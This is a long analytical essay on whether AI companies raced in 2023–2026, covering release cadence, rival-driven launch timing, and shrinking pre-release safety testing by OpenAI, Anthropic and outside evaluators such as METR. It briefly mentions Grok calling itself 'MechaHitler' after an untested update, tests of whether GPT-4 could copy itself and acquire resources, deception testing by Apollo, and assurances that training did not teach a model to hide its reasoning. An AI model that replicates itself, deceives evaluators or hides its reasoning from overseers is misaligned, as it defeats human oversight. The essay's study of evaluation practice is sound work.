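Critics of the word "race" deny different things. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, questions whether states are racing. In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI, which its leaders had not made a national priority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion elsewhere that the story of such a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the underlying logic, that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win".

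But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accepted that American companies were racing. They wrote that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies", with fear of Chinese AGI as the justification. One of the best-known sceptics of the race therefore agrees with the 2023 predictions about companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a stricter definition, under which an actor is racing only if its main motive in AI development is to reach AGI before the others. They thought no such race was under way in mid-2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. This is reasonable evidence about governments but poor evidence about companies, which hire each other's researchers precisely because they compete. A company could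 also cut its tests short for fear of a rival without meeting this definition of racing.

Their argument about what the winner would gain is more useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, as people who favour racing assume. If AI improves through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Staying fifteen levels ahead would be hard, because rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They rate AI companies' computer security at about two or three on a five-point scale, where five would stop a determined and well-funded state.

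They worked out the consequences in three versions of a payoff table for two countries, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

| What the countries do | Payoffs that advocates of racing assume | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races (each gets) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
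| Both race (each gets) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two versions, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the third, a country that races alone does only as well as it would under mutual restraint, so neither gains by breaking away first. That improvement is fragile, because racing still beats holding back, 1 against 0, if the other country races. A government with any doubt about its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore put their hopes in agreements that countries can verify and enforce, and more cautiously in deterrence.

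The prize matters just as much in the two-company game. With a prize of 100, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is between about 8 and 51 percent. With a prize of 10, the range is 33 to 55 percent. With no prize, it narrows to 50 to 58 percent, and below 50 percent both companies are better off going fast. So the critics are right that a large prize makes a race much more likely, but even a modest prize is sufficient if the product is dangerous enough. The prize need not be world domination. In Toner's account, companies need to look like the leader to attract researchers and investors, and every release gives them another chance to do so.

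Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI has no finish line. The space race had the Moon as its goal, but AI companies trade places at the top of the rankings month by month. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects in AI, where each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, so a leading company cannot easily keep its customers. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and know-how that are harder to copy.

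Short leads could increase or reduce the pressure on companies to rush. A company whose rivals are always a few months behind has to keep moving quickly to stay ahead. But it can also hold a model back for a few months and expect to catch up afterwards, as Anthropic did with Claude. One company's experience is too little to show which effect is stronger.

### Is this how new technology normally behaves?

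*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats these developments as ordinary. Software companies release updates often because updates cost little to distribute and can be corrected later, so frequent releases are weak evidence of a race by themselves. Lax safety is not unusual either. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, new technologies normally pass through "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

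They accept that companies do race. They call races to the bottom on safety "extremely common" in industrial history and cite steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. In each case, companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, and the race ended when regulation made the companies bear it. They expect the same for AI, industry by industry, but leave military AI out of their argument.

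Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and came to lead the field. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and was set to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe these differences in safety partly explain the outcomes. The result resembles a race to the top, but it took a regulator to revoke Cruise's licence, and chatbot developers needed no such licence. Their counterexample is social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors toward more addictive feeds. The market did not correct this because, unlike a car crash, harm from a particular feed is hard to trace. Whether competition makes frontier models safer depends largely on how easily their harms can be traced. If a model gave a weapons maker a small amount of help, the harm would be closer to that of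 a social media feed.

They are less worried about competition between countries. An accident with a civilian AI system mostly hurts people in the country that allowed it, so a government that drops its safety rules harms its own citizens first. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but no comparable race followed in nuclear power.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. It argues that they look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Doctors did not wait for their hospitals to approve an AI system, and 76 percent of those in one survey already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The reply also describes how an untested update to Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to call itself "MechaHitler"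 in July 2025. xAI took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on using it. That is a serious problem for the view that the market punishes carelessness, though a single scandal can't show how much it hurt xAI in the long run.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many people find their account of the economics useful but remain unconvinced about safety. That position is consistent, because AI could spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did while a few companies still cut corners in building it.

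### How talk of a race can create one

The argument that the story of an AI race carries its own risks, whether or not anyone is racing, predates ChatGPT. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) credits it to a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Suppose American officials believe that China is rushing to build AGI. They relax safety rules and spend more to stay ahead. Chinese officials see the build-up, cannot be sure of the motive and respond with their own, which the Americans take as proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, the term in international relations for a situation in which each side's defensive measures look like a threat to the other.

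Some evidence supports parts of the mechanism. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held just as the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this wording made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The article also reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The article draws on a paper its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his view, and one remark at a meeting is weak evidence about Chinese policy.

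The same logic applies to companies. When Nadella publicly declared a race, he gave Google's managers a new reason to hurry, whatever they had already planned. Arbel and Tokson add that a race can serve as "a convenient alibi" for laboratories that neglect safety for other reasons. If so, an executive's statement that a rival forced a decision may be an excuse, which makes it weaker evidence that competition was the cause.

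This argument can become outdated, because critics who warn that talk of a race will start one must eventually say whether it has. Arbel and Tokson deny that the race is real, yet they cite "race pressures to speed ahead" when they explain why security at American AI companies is often inadequate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote that by June 2026 there were two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. If he is right about the second, the critics' claim that there was no real race may have been true in 2025 but no longer true a year later.

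### Where the three views disagree

| Point | Race to the bottom | Race to the top | No real race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Companies release models sooner than they would if rivals were not close behind | Companies move fast, but a careful leader can delay a model and stay competitive | Short cycles are normal for software and prove little about safety |
| Depth of testing | Testing falls behind the models' growing dangers | Testing deepens as rivals adopt the leader's methods and customers punish failures | Testing depends on whether the developer pays for accidents, which varies by industry |
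| Strength of promises | Companies loosen a promise once keeping it would cost them ground | Promises spread between companies and change what they do | Promises matter less than regulation and liability |
| Role of states | Companies cannot stop alone, so governments have to impose limits, but national rivalry makes governments reluctant | Governments can turn the best voluntary practices into law | Governments can start a race by declaring one, and ordinary regulation works if they don't |
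| Cause | Fear of losing to rivals lowers safety | Rivalry raises safety when customers and peers reward it | Ordinary commercial motives explain most of what companies did, and "race" is often the excuse |

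## Whether companies released models faster

AI companies released new models far more often in 2025 than in 2023. Critics of the word "race" call this normal for software, while supporters of the 2023 warnings see companies pushing one another to move faster. Industry-wide figures aren't enough to show which view is right, because they overstate how much any one company sped up.

### Why the published counts disagree

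The most dramatic figures come from Segreto's newsletter essay *The Release Clock*, which covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Segreto counts 8 flagship releases in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. The average gap between consecutive releases by any of the seven companies was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Segreto warns that this fall is "largely a composition effect", meaning that more companies were releasing models.

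Suppose five companies each release a model every 150 days, evenly spaced. Someone watching all five sees a new model every 30 days. If two more companies join at the same pace, the pooled gap falls to 21 days although no company has sped up. In general, the companies' release rates add together, so if the companies' own intervals are T₁, T₂ and so on, the pooled gap G is

$$G = \frac{1}{1/T_1 + 1/T_2 + \dots + 1/T_n}$$

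Five companies that cut their intervals from 150 days to 107 would also produce a pooled gap of 21 days.

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* lists NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon as having joined the five big American developers near the frontier by early 2025. But the increase in releases in Segreto's data did not come only from new entrants. OpenAI's average interval between releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55. At those rates, the two companies account for roughly 7 of the 12 extra releases in 2025.

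SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up. Google's pace was flat until a burst in spring 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta's declined. SwiftAlerts excluded minor updates and did not cover xAI or Moonshot, which is why it counted 44 releases by mid-2026 and Segreto counted 67. Its comparison extends into 2026, so some of the acceleration it found came after 2025.

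In 2024, developers announced about two models a month trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. That is about 24 models for the year, twice Segreto's figure.

### A count with the companies held fixed

Counting the same companies each year removes the composition effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released large language models in each of the three years, and Epoch AI publishes dates and scores for most of them. The count below includes a release if the model scored higher than all of the company's earlier models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Models launched together count as one release.

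| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | GPT-4 Turbo update (9 Apr), GPT-4o (13 May), GPT-4o update (6 Aug), o1-preview and o1-mini (12 Sep), o1 (17 Dec) | o3 (16 Apr), o3-pro (10 Jun), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5 Pro (7 Oct), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) |
| Anthropic | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude Instant (9 Aug) | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), Claude 3.5 Sonnet update (22 Oct) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Claude Opus 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) |
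| Google | PaLM 2 (17 May), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (14 May), Gemini 1.5 Pro update (24 Sep), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan), Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), Gemini 2.5 Pro update (5 Jun), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| Meta | LLaMA (24 Feb), Llama 2 (18 Jul) | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) |

The dates come from Epoch, except for the first Claude's, which comes from Segreto. Epoch's table also lacks Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released in February 2024. Including it would probably give Google four releases in both 2024 and 2025. Most people would call GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, a flagship, but it does not qualify because it scored slightly below the original GPT-4.

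The averages below assign each interval to the year in which it ended.

| Company | Releases 2023 | Releases 2024 | Releases 2025 | Average interval 2024 (days) | Average interval 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 5 | 5 | 129 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 5 | 147 | 80 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 4 | 121 | 86 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 1 | 186 | 256 |
| All four, pooled | 8 | 13 | 15 | 28 | 24 |

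Together the four companies went from 13 releases in 2024 to 15 in 2025, a rise of 15 percent, far less than the doubling in Segreto's count. Adding two newer companies, xAI and DeepSeek, under the same rule brings the totals to 16 and 22, a rise of 38 percent.

OpenAI sped up once, in the spring of 2024, and then kept to about the same pace. Its average interval between releases was much longer in 2024 than in 2025 only because the 2024 figure includes the 392 days between GPT-4 and the GPT-4 Turbo update. Without that interval, the average was 63 days in 2024 and 72 in 2025. There is stronger evidence that Anthropic sped up during 2025, when its intervals were 125, 87, 75, 55 and 56 days.

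Segreto's much shorter intervals for OpenAI probably reflect 2025 releases such as o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, none of which beat OpenAI's previous best score. Customers had more models to choose from, but OpenAI didn't replace its most capable model any more often than before.

Even the fixed count includes some very small improvements, such as GPT-5 Pro, which scored 0.3 points above GPT-5. The four companies made 11 releases in 2024 and 10 in 2025 that beat the company's last qualifying model by at least two points. From September 2024 onward, OpenAI's came at fairly steady intervals of 96, 120, 113 and 126 days. Two points is within Epoch's margin of error for many models, so this stricter count is only a rough check.

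The models did improve faster. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models and by 14 points a year once OpenAI had introduced reasoning models such as o1. At the new rate, what had been a year's progress took about five months. A company that kept the same interval between releases therefore had less time to study each gain in ability. Epoch dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models, though, and its figures don't show whether rivalry contributed.

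Leads also became shorter. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Many of those changes were from one OpenAI model to the next. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI had the highest-scoring model from September 2024 to the end of 2025, except for 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI regained the lead so quickly both times that it may have moved its release dates.

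### Episodes in which a rival may have moved a date

According to Fortune (2025), Google declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten Google's search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and opened it to the public on 21 March. The six-week wait suggests that Google hurried the announcement more than the product. The Code Red is good evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's priorities, but it is unclear from these dates when Google would otherwise have launched Bard.

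OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google had announced the conference date well in advance, so OpenAI could easily have timed the launch to take attention from it. That would have required moving the launch by only days or weeks. A wait of months is what would matter for safety, and the two dates aren't enough to establish whether OpenAI had earlier planned one.

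One-day gaps also occur by chance. If 13 releases were randomly timed over a year, 28 days apart on average, the probability that at least two would fall within a day of each other is more than a third. If companies regularly timed releases to respond to one another, the dates would bunch together more than random dates do. The median gap between random dates is about 69 percent of the average gap, and bunching would lower that percentage. In 2025 the four companies' average gap was 24 days and their median gap was 17, almost exactly the ratio expected by chance. In 2024 their releases were more evenly spaced than random dates would be. With so few releases, this test could miss a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that companies generally responded to each other within days.

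The response to DeepSeek looks at first like the clearest case of competition speeding up releases. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Epoch AI wrote at the end of the year that R1 had matched OpenAI's o1, although its later index puts R1 about three points lower. DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's App Store the following weekend. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported that some technology and energy shares had fallen sharply and that President Trump had called the model a wake-up call for American industry. On Monday 27 January, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring some releases forward and called it "invigorating to have a new competitor", in a post quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

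OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, four days later, on 31 January, following a schedule set before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI had previewed o3-mini in December. Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) quoted Altman on 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, as saying that the model was finished and would launch in a couple of weeks. NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon* gave the planned date as the end of January.

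Altman didn't name the releases he meant to bring forward. They may have included GPT-4.5, which followed on 27 February, or ChatGPT features, which a count of models would not include. OpenAI's next real advance, o3, arrived 120 days after o1, and GPT-5 followed 113 days later, so the promise didn't visibly change the pace of OpenAI's most capable models. It is still evidence that Altman felt pressure from DeepSeek, or wanted investors to think he was responding to it.

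Google may have had more influence on the launch of o3. Altman announced on 4 April 2025, days after Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken the top score, that OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model "after all", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Going To Release O3 And O4-Mini* (2025). The words "after all" show that OpenAI had changed its plan but not why, and it could have had other reasons to release a model it had first previewed four months earlier.

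The release of GPT-5.2 is the best documented. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and would delay work on AI agents and advertising to make it possible. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and 28 days after GPT-5.1.

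OpenAI denied that Google had determined GPT-5.2's release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives said business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, and Kahn pointed out that it must therefore have been complete before Altman's memo. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build the model in ten days, but weaker evidence that the launch date wasn't a response to Gemini 3, which had come out 23 days before GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have had a nearly finished model in mid-November and then decided to launch it in December instead of later.

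Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) adds that Simo denied any rush and said OpenAI was proud of releasing models quickly. But Bellan's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* (2025) mentions reports that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. If those reports are right, OpenAI chose an earlier date over a better product, as one would expect of a company worried about a rival. The employees' request concerned the model's quality, so it is not evidence that OpenAI skipped safety work.

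The code red was not unusual either. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used such declarations whenever it wanted staff to concentrate on one thing. This one probably slowed down as many products as it sped up. Keegan, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, described Altman as pausing work on a video app and even on the pursuit of AGI. Delaying AGI work to defend a chatbot is competition, but not the kind that most worried people writing in 2023.

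### Models that companies held back

If waiting put companies too far behind their competitors, they would rarely delay a model that was ready to sell. OpenAI delayed one twice in the summer of 2025, for different reasons. The model, later called gpt-oss, was its first language model since GPT-2 with open weights, so anyone could download the numbers that make it work and run it without OpenAI. The headline of *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) presented the release as an attempt to get off the "wrong side of history", after R1 had made OpenAI's secrecy look outdated.

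OpenAI first planned to release gpt-oss in June. Altman postponed it because the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. The delay was meant to improve the product, which a company in a race has good reason to do, since releasing a disappointing model can hurt it more than releasing one late.

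In July, about a week before the new launch date, OpenAI postponed the release without setting another date. Altman said the team needed time for further safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the research executive Aidan Clark as explaining that "This one can't be deprecated". Once people have downloaded a model, OpenAI can't withdraw it as it can one that runs on its own servers. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks late.

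OpenAI also published a serious test of the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking, as a malicious user might. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used exercises that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its high-risk threshold in both fields, but it was slightly better at biology than the open models already available. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

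This is evidence against the simplest version of the 2023 warning, because OpenAI delayed the launch to do more safety work. But the delay was only three weeks, which is short even by the standards of 2025, and OpenAI did not lose its lead, since the larger gpt-oss model scored about six points below o3 on Epoch's index. If a release is acceptable whenever it adds little to the danger that rivals' open models already pose, each careless release by one company makes the next release by another easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues did not rely only on the comparison with other open models, since they also compared gpt-oss with o3.

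Meta's delays seem to have had nothing to do with safety. It announced Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025 but did not release it that year, amid press reports that the model had improved too little. Epoch's table lists a Meta model called Muse Spark in April 2026, while Segreto and SwiftAlerts both say that Meta had released no frontier model by that summer. Either way, Meta went at least a year between leading models. Of the four companies, Meta fell furthest behind and released the fewest models. Falling behind may have made its managers want to hurry, but Meta couldn't release a competitive model before it had built one.

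Anthropic and OpenAI both limited the release of new models in 2026. In April, Anthropic shared Mythos, which had powerful cybersecurity abilities, only with selected partners. The Information reported that OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked it to, and that officials approved customers one at a time. Altman told staff that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, so OpenAI's limited release is weak evidence of voluntary restraint. Anthropic's decision is better evidence that a company could hold back a powerful model under intense competition. Neither case shows what the companies would have done in 2024, when their models were less dangerous.

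Investigators would need each company's internal schedules, as well as its launch dates, to tell whether rivals made it release models sooner. The schedules would have to show when a model finished training, the launch date planned at that point, and every later change with the reason staff gave for it. Investigators could then check whether companies moved dates forward more often in the weeks after a rival's launch than in other weeks. For GPT-5.2, the useful document would be OpenAI's launch plan as of 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out. For o3-mini, a public statement made three days before DeepSeek released R1 was enough to show that R1 had not forced the launch.

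## Whether safety testing was cut short

A company can release models more often and still be careful if it tests each one as thoroughly as before. OpenAI appears not to have done so. Its reported testing periods shrank from six months for GPT-4 to one week for GPT-4o, and to less than a week for some o3 testers. But the three figures measure different things, and METR, an outside group that tests OpenAI's models, had more time with them in mid-2025 than a year earlier.

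### Three testing periods

OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launching the model in March 2023. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, the same month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour. Part of the six months went into changing the model. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4* (2023), describes the period as time spent making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned". On 10 March, four days before the release, OpenAI staff tested the launch version by trying to provoke bad answers, though they had tested similar versions earlier.

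The Washington Post reported the one-week figure for GPT-4o in July 2024, in the article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that safety staff felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic harm to meet OpenAI's May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

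A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took a single week. He called the week sufficient but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed", and said the team had concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." His team had held practice runs for several weeks and had booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested.

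Lindsey Held, the OpenAI spokesperson who denied that the company had cut corners, said it would allow more time in future. She also said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that these tests had delayed the voice feature until the autumn.

The critics and the company's representative agree that the tests took a week, so that fact is about as well established as anonymous sources can make it. They disagree about whether a week was enough. Many employees were dismayed, although they had expected GPT-4o to pass. Under the fallback plan, a bad result could have changed which version OpenAI released, but apparently not the release date.

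Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported the figure for o3 in April 2025, a few days before the model's launch. Goldbach (2025) reprinted her article in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, and some o3 testers had less than a week. People familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures". One person testing o3 called the hurry "reckless" and said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less.

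OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o3 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported period | Six months | One week | Less than a week for some testers |
| What it covers | All safety work, including changes to the model | Tests for catastrophic risks | Individual testers' access |
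| Who reported it | OpenAI | Three anonymous people, with confirmation from an OpenAI representative | People familiar with the testing, in an article with eight sources |
| OpenAI's position | Gave the figure itself | The week was sufficient but "squeezed" | Automation had made testing faster |

### Problems with the comparison

A like-for-like comparison gives a smaller decline. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to help collect published access times for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and spot-checked them. Outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch. The Financial Times' sources said testers had six months with GPT-4. Outside testing was therefore shorter for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, but still much longer than a week. OpenAI had shown o3 publicly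 in December 2024, so its own staff had some version of it for about four months before the release.

GPT-4 may also be an unusual baseline. OpenAI was developing many of its tests and safeguards for the first time, which takes longer than reusing them. It also had no close rival, since GPT-4 went on to lead Epoch's index for about a year. Supporters of the 2023 warnings can reasonably answer that the lack of a rival fits their view, because a company with a comfortable lead has time to spend six months on testing. GPT-4 alone can't show whether testing took six months because the methods were new or because OpenAI was so far ahead.

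The long preparation did not include especially deep testing of every danger. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team later became METR, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC found the model ineffective at this. But OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and never gave ARC the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ARC itself called its testing "insufficient for many reasons".

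Another difficulty is that the three models were not equally new. GPT-4o belonged to the same generation as GPT-4 and was new mainly in how it handled sound and images. A company can reasonably spend less time testing such a model than its first of a new kind. A week of testing is more worrying for o3 than for GPT-4o, because METR found o3 more capable than any other public model it had tested.

All three cases also come from OpenAI, so they don't show how long Google, Meta or xAI tested their models. There may be more reports about OpenAI simply because more of its employees were willing to talk to reporters.

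OpenAI's point about automation is plausible, but it applies only to dangers that somebody has already thought of. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Once testers know about such an ability, they can write an automated test and check the next model for it in an afternoon, but a new ability may again take two months to find.

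Criddle's sources also had complaints that had little to do with testing time. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models on specialised material, such as virology data, to see how much they could help someone determined to misuse them, but it had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that without such tests companies might be underestimating the worst risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed method for this kind of test. It did run a thorough test of this kind on gpt-oss that summer.

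The other complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions saved before the model was finished, and then released something slightly different. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. Outsiders cannot verify that without both versions, and OpenAI had acknowledged relevant differences between the tested and released versions of GPT-4.

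### How much time outside testers had

Outside testers have published how long they had access to some models, which is better evidence than anonymous recollections. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's list. They include access times for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time with the model |
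|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | Less than a week |
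| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |

The time METR had to test OpenAI's models roughly tripled between o1-preview and GPT-5, then fell somewhat. Anthropic gave outside testers about a week in 2025 and less in early 2026. It described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". This fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top, since in these cases the company that presents itself as the careful one gave outsiders less time than OpenAI did. But these are only the cases with published durations, and a company's own staff may test for much longer than outsiders do.

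The testers' comments mostly match the numbers. After six days with o1-preview, METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before the release. METR called its time with o3 "relatively short" and expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

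In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of earlier models. OpenAI gave METR access on 10 July, four weeks before the release, and answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the exercise "a big step forward". METR's account is the best evidence against a steady decline in safety testing, because METR had complained about OpenAI's earlier arrangements and had no obvious reason to flatter the company.

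METR still needed OpenAI's goodwill. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max begins with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The report also lists assurances from OpenAI that METR's conclusions depended on, including that nothing in training had encouraged the model to hide its reasoning. METR assumed these assurances were true without verifying them.

More recent evidence suggests that the long access to GPT-5 did not become normal. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share one connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit, which further reduced how much testing they could do. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access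 is voluntary. Axios did not name the companies or the models, so its report is hard to compare with the 2025 figures, but it weakens the case that those figures marked the start of a lasting improvement.

### What a short test misses

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most outside evaluations. Of the testers in the table, only METR had access to a model that long before release. It had GPT-5 for four weeks and spent three of them on active work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains what testers lose when they have less time.

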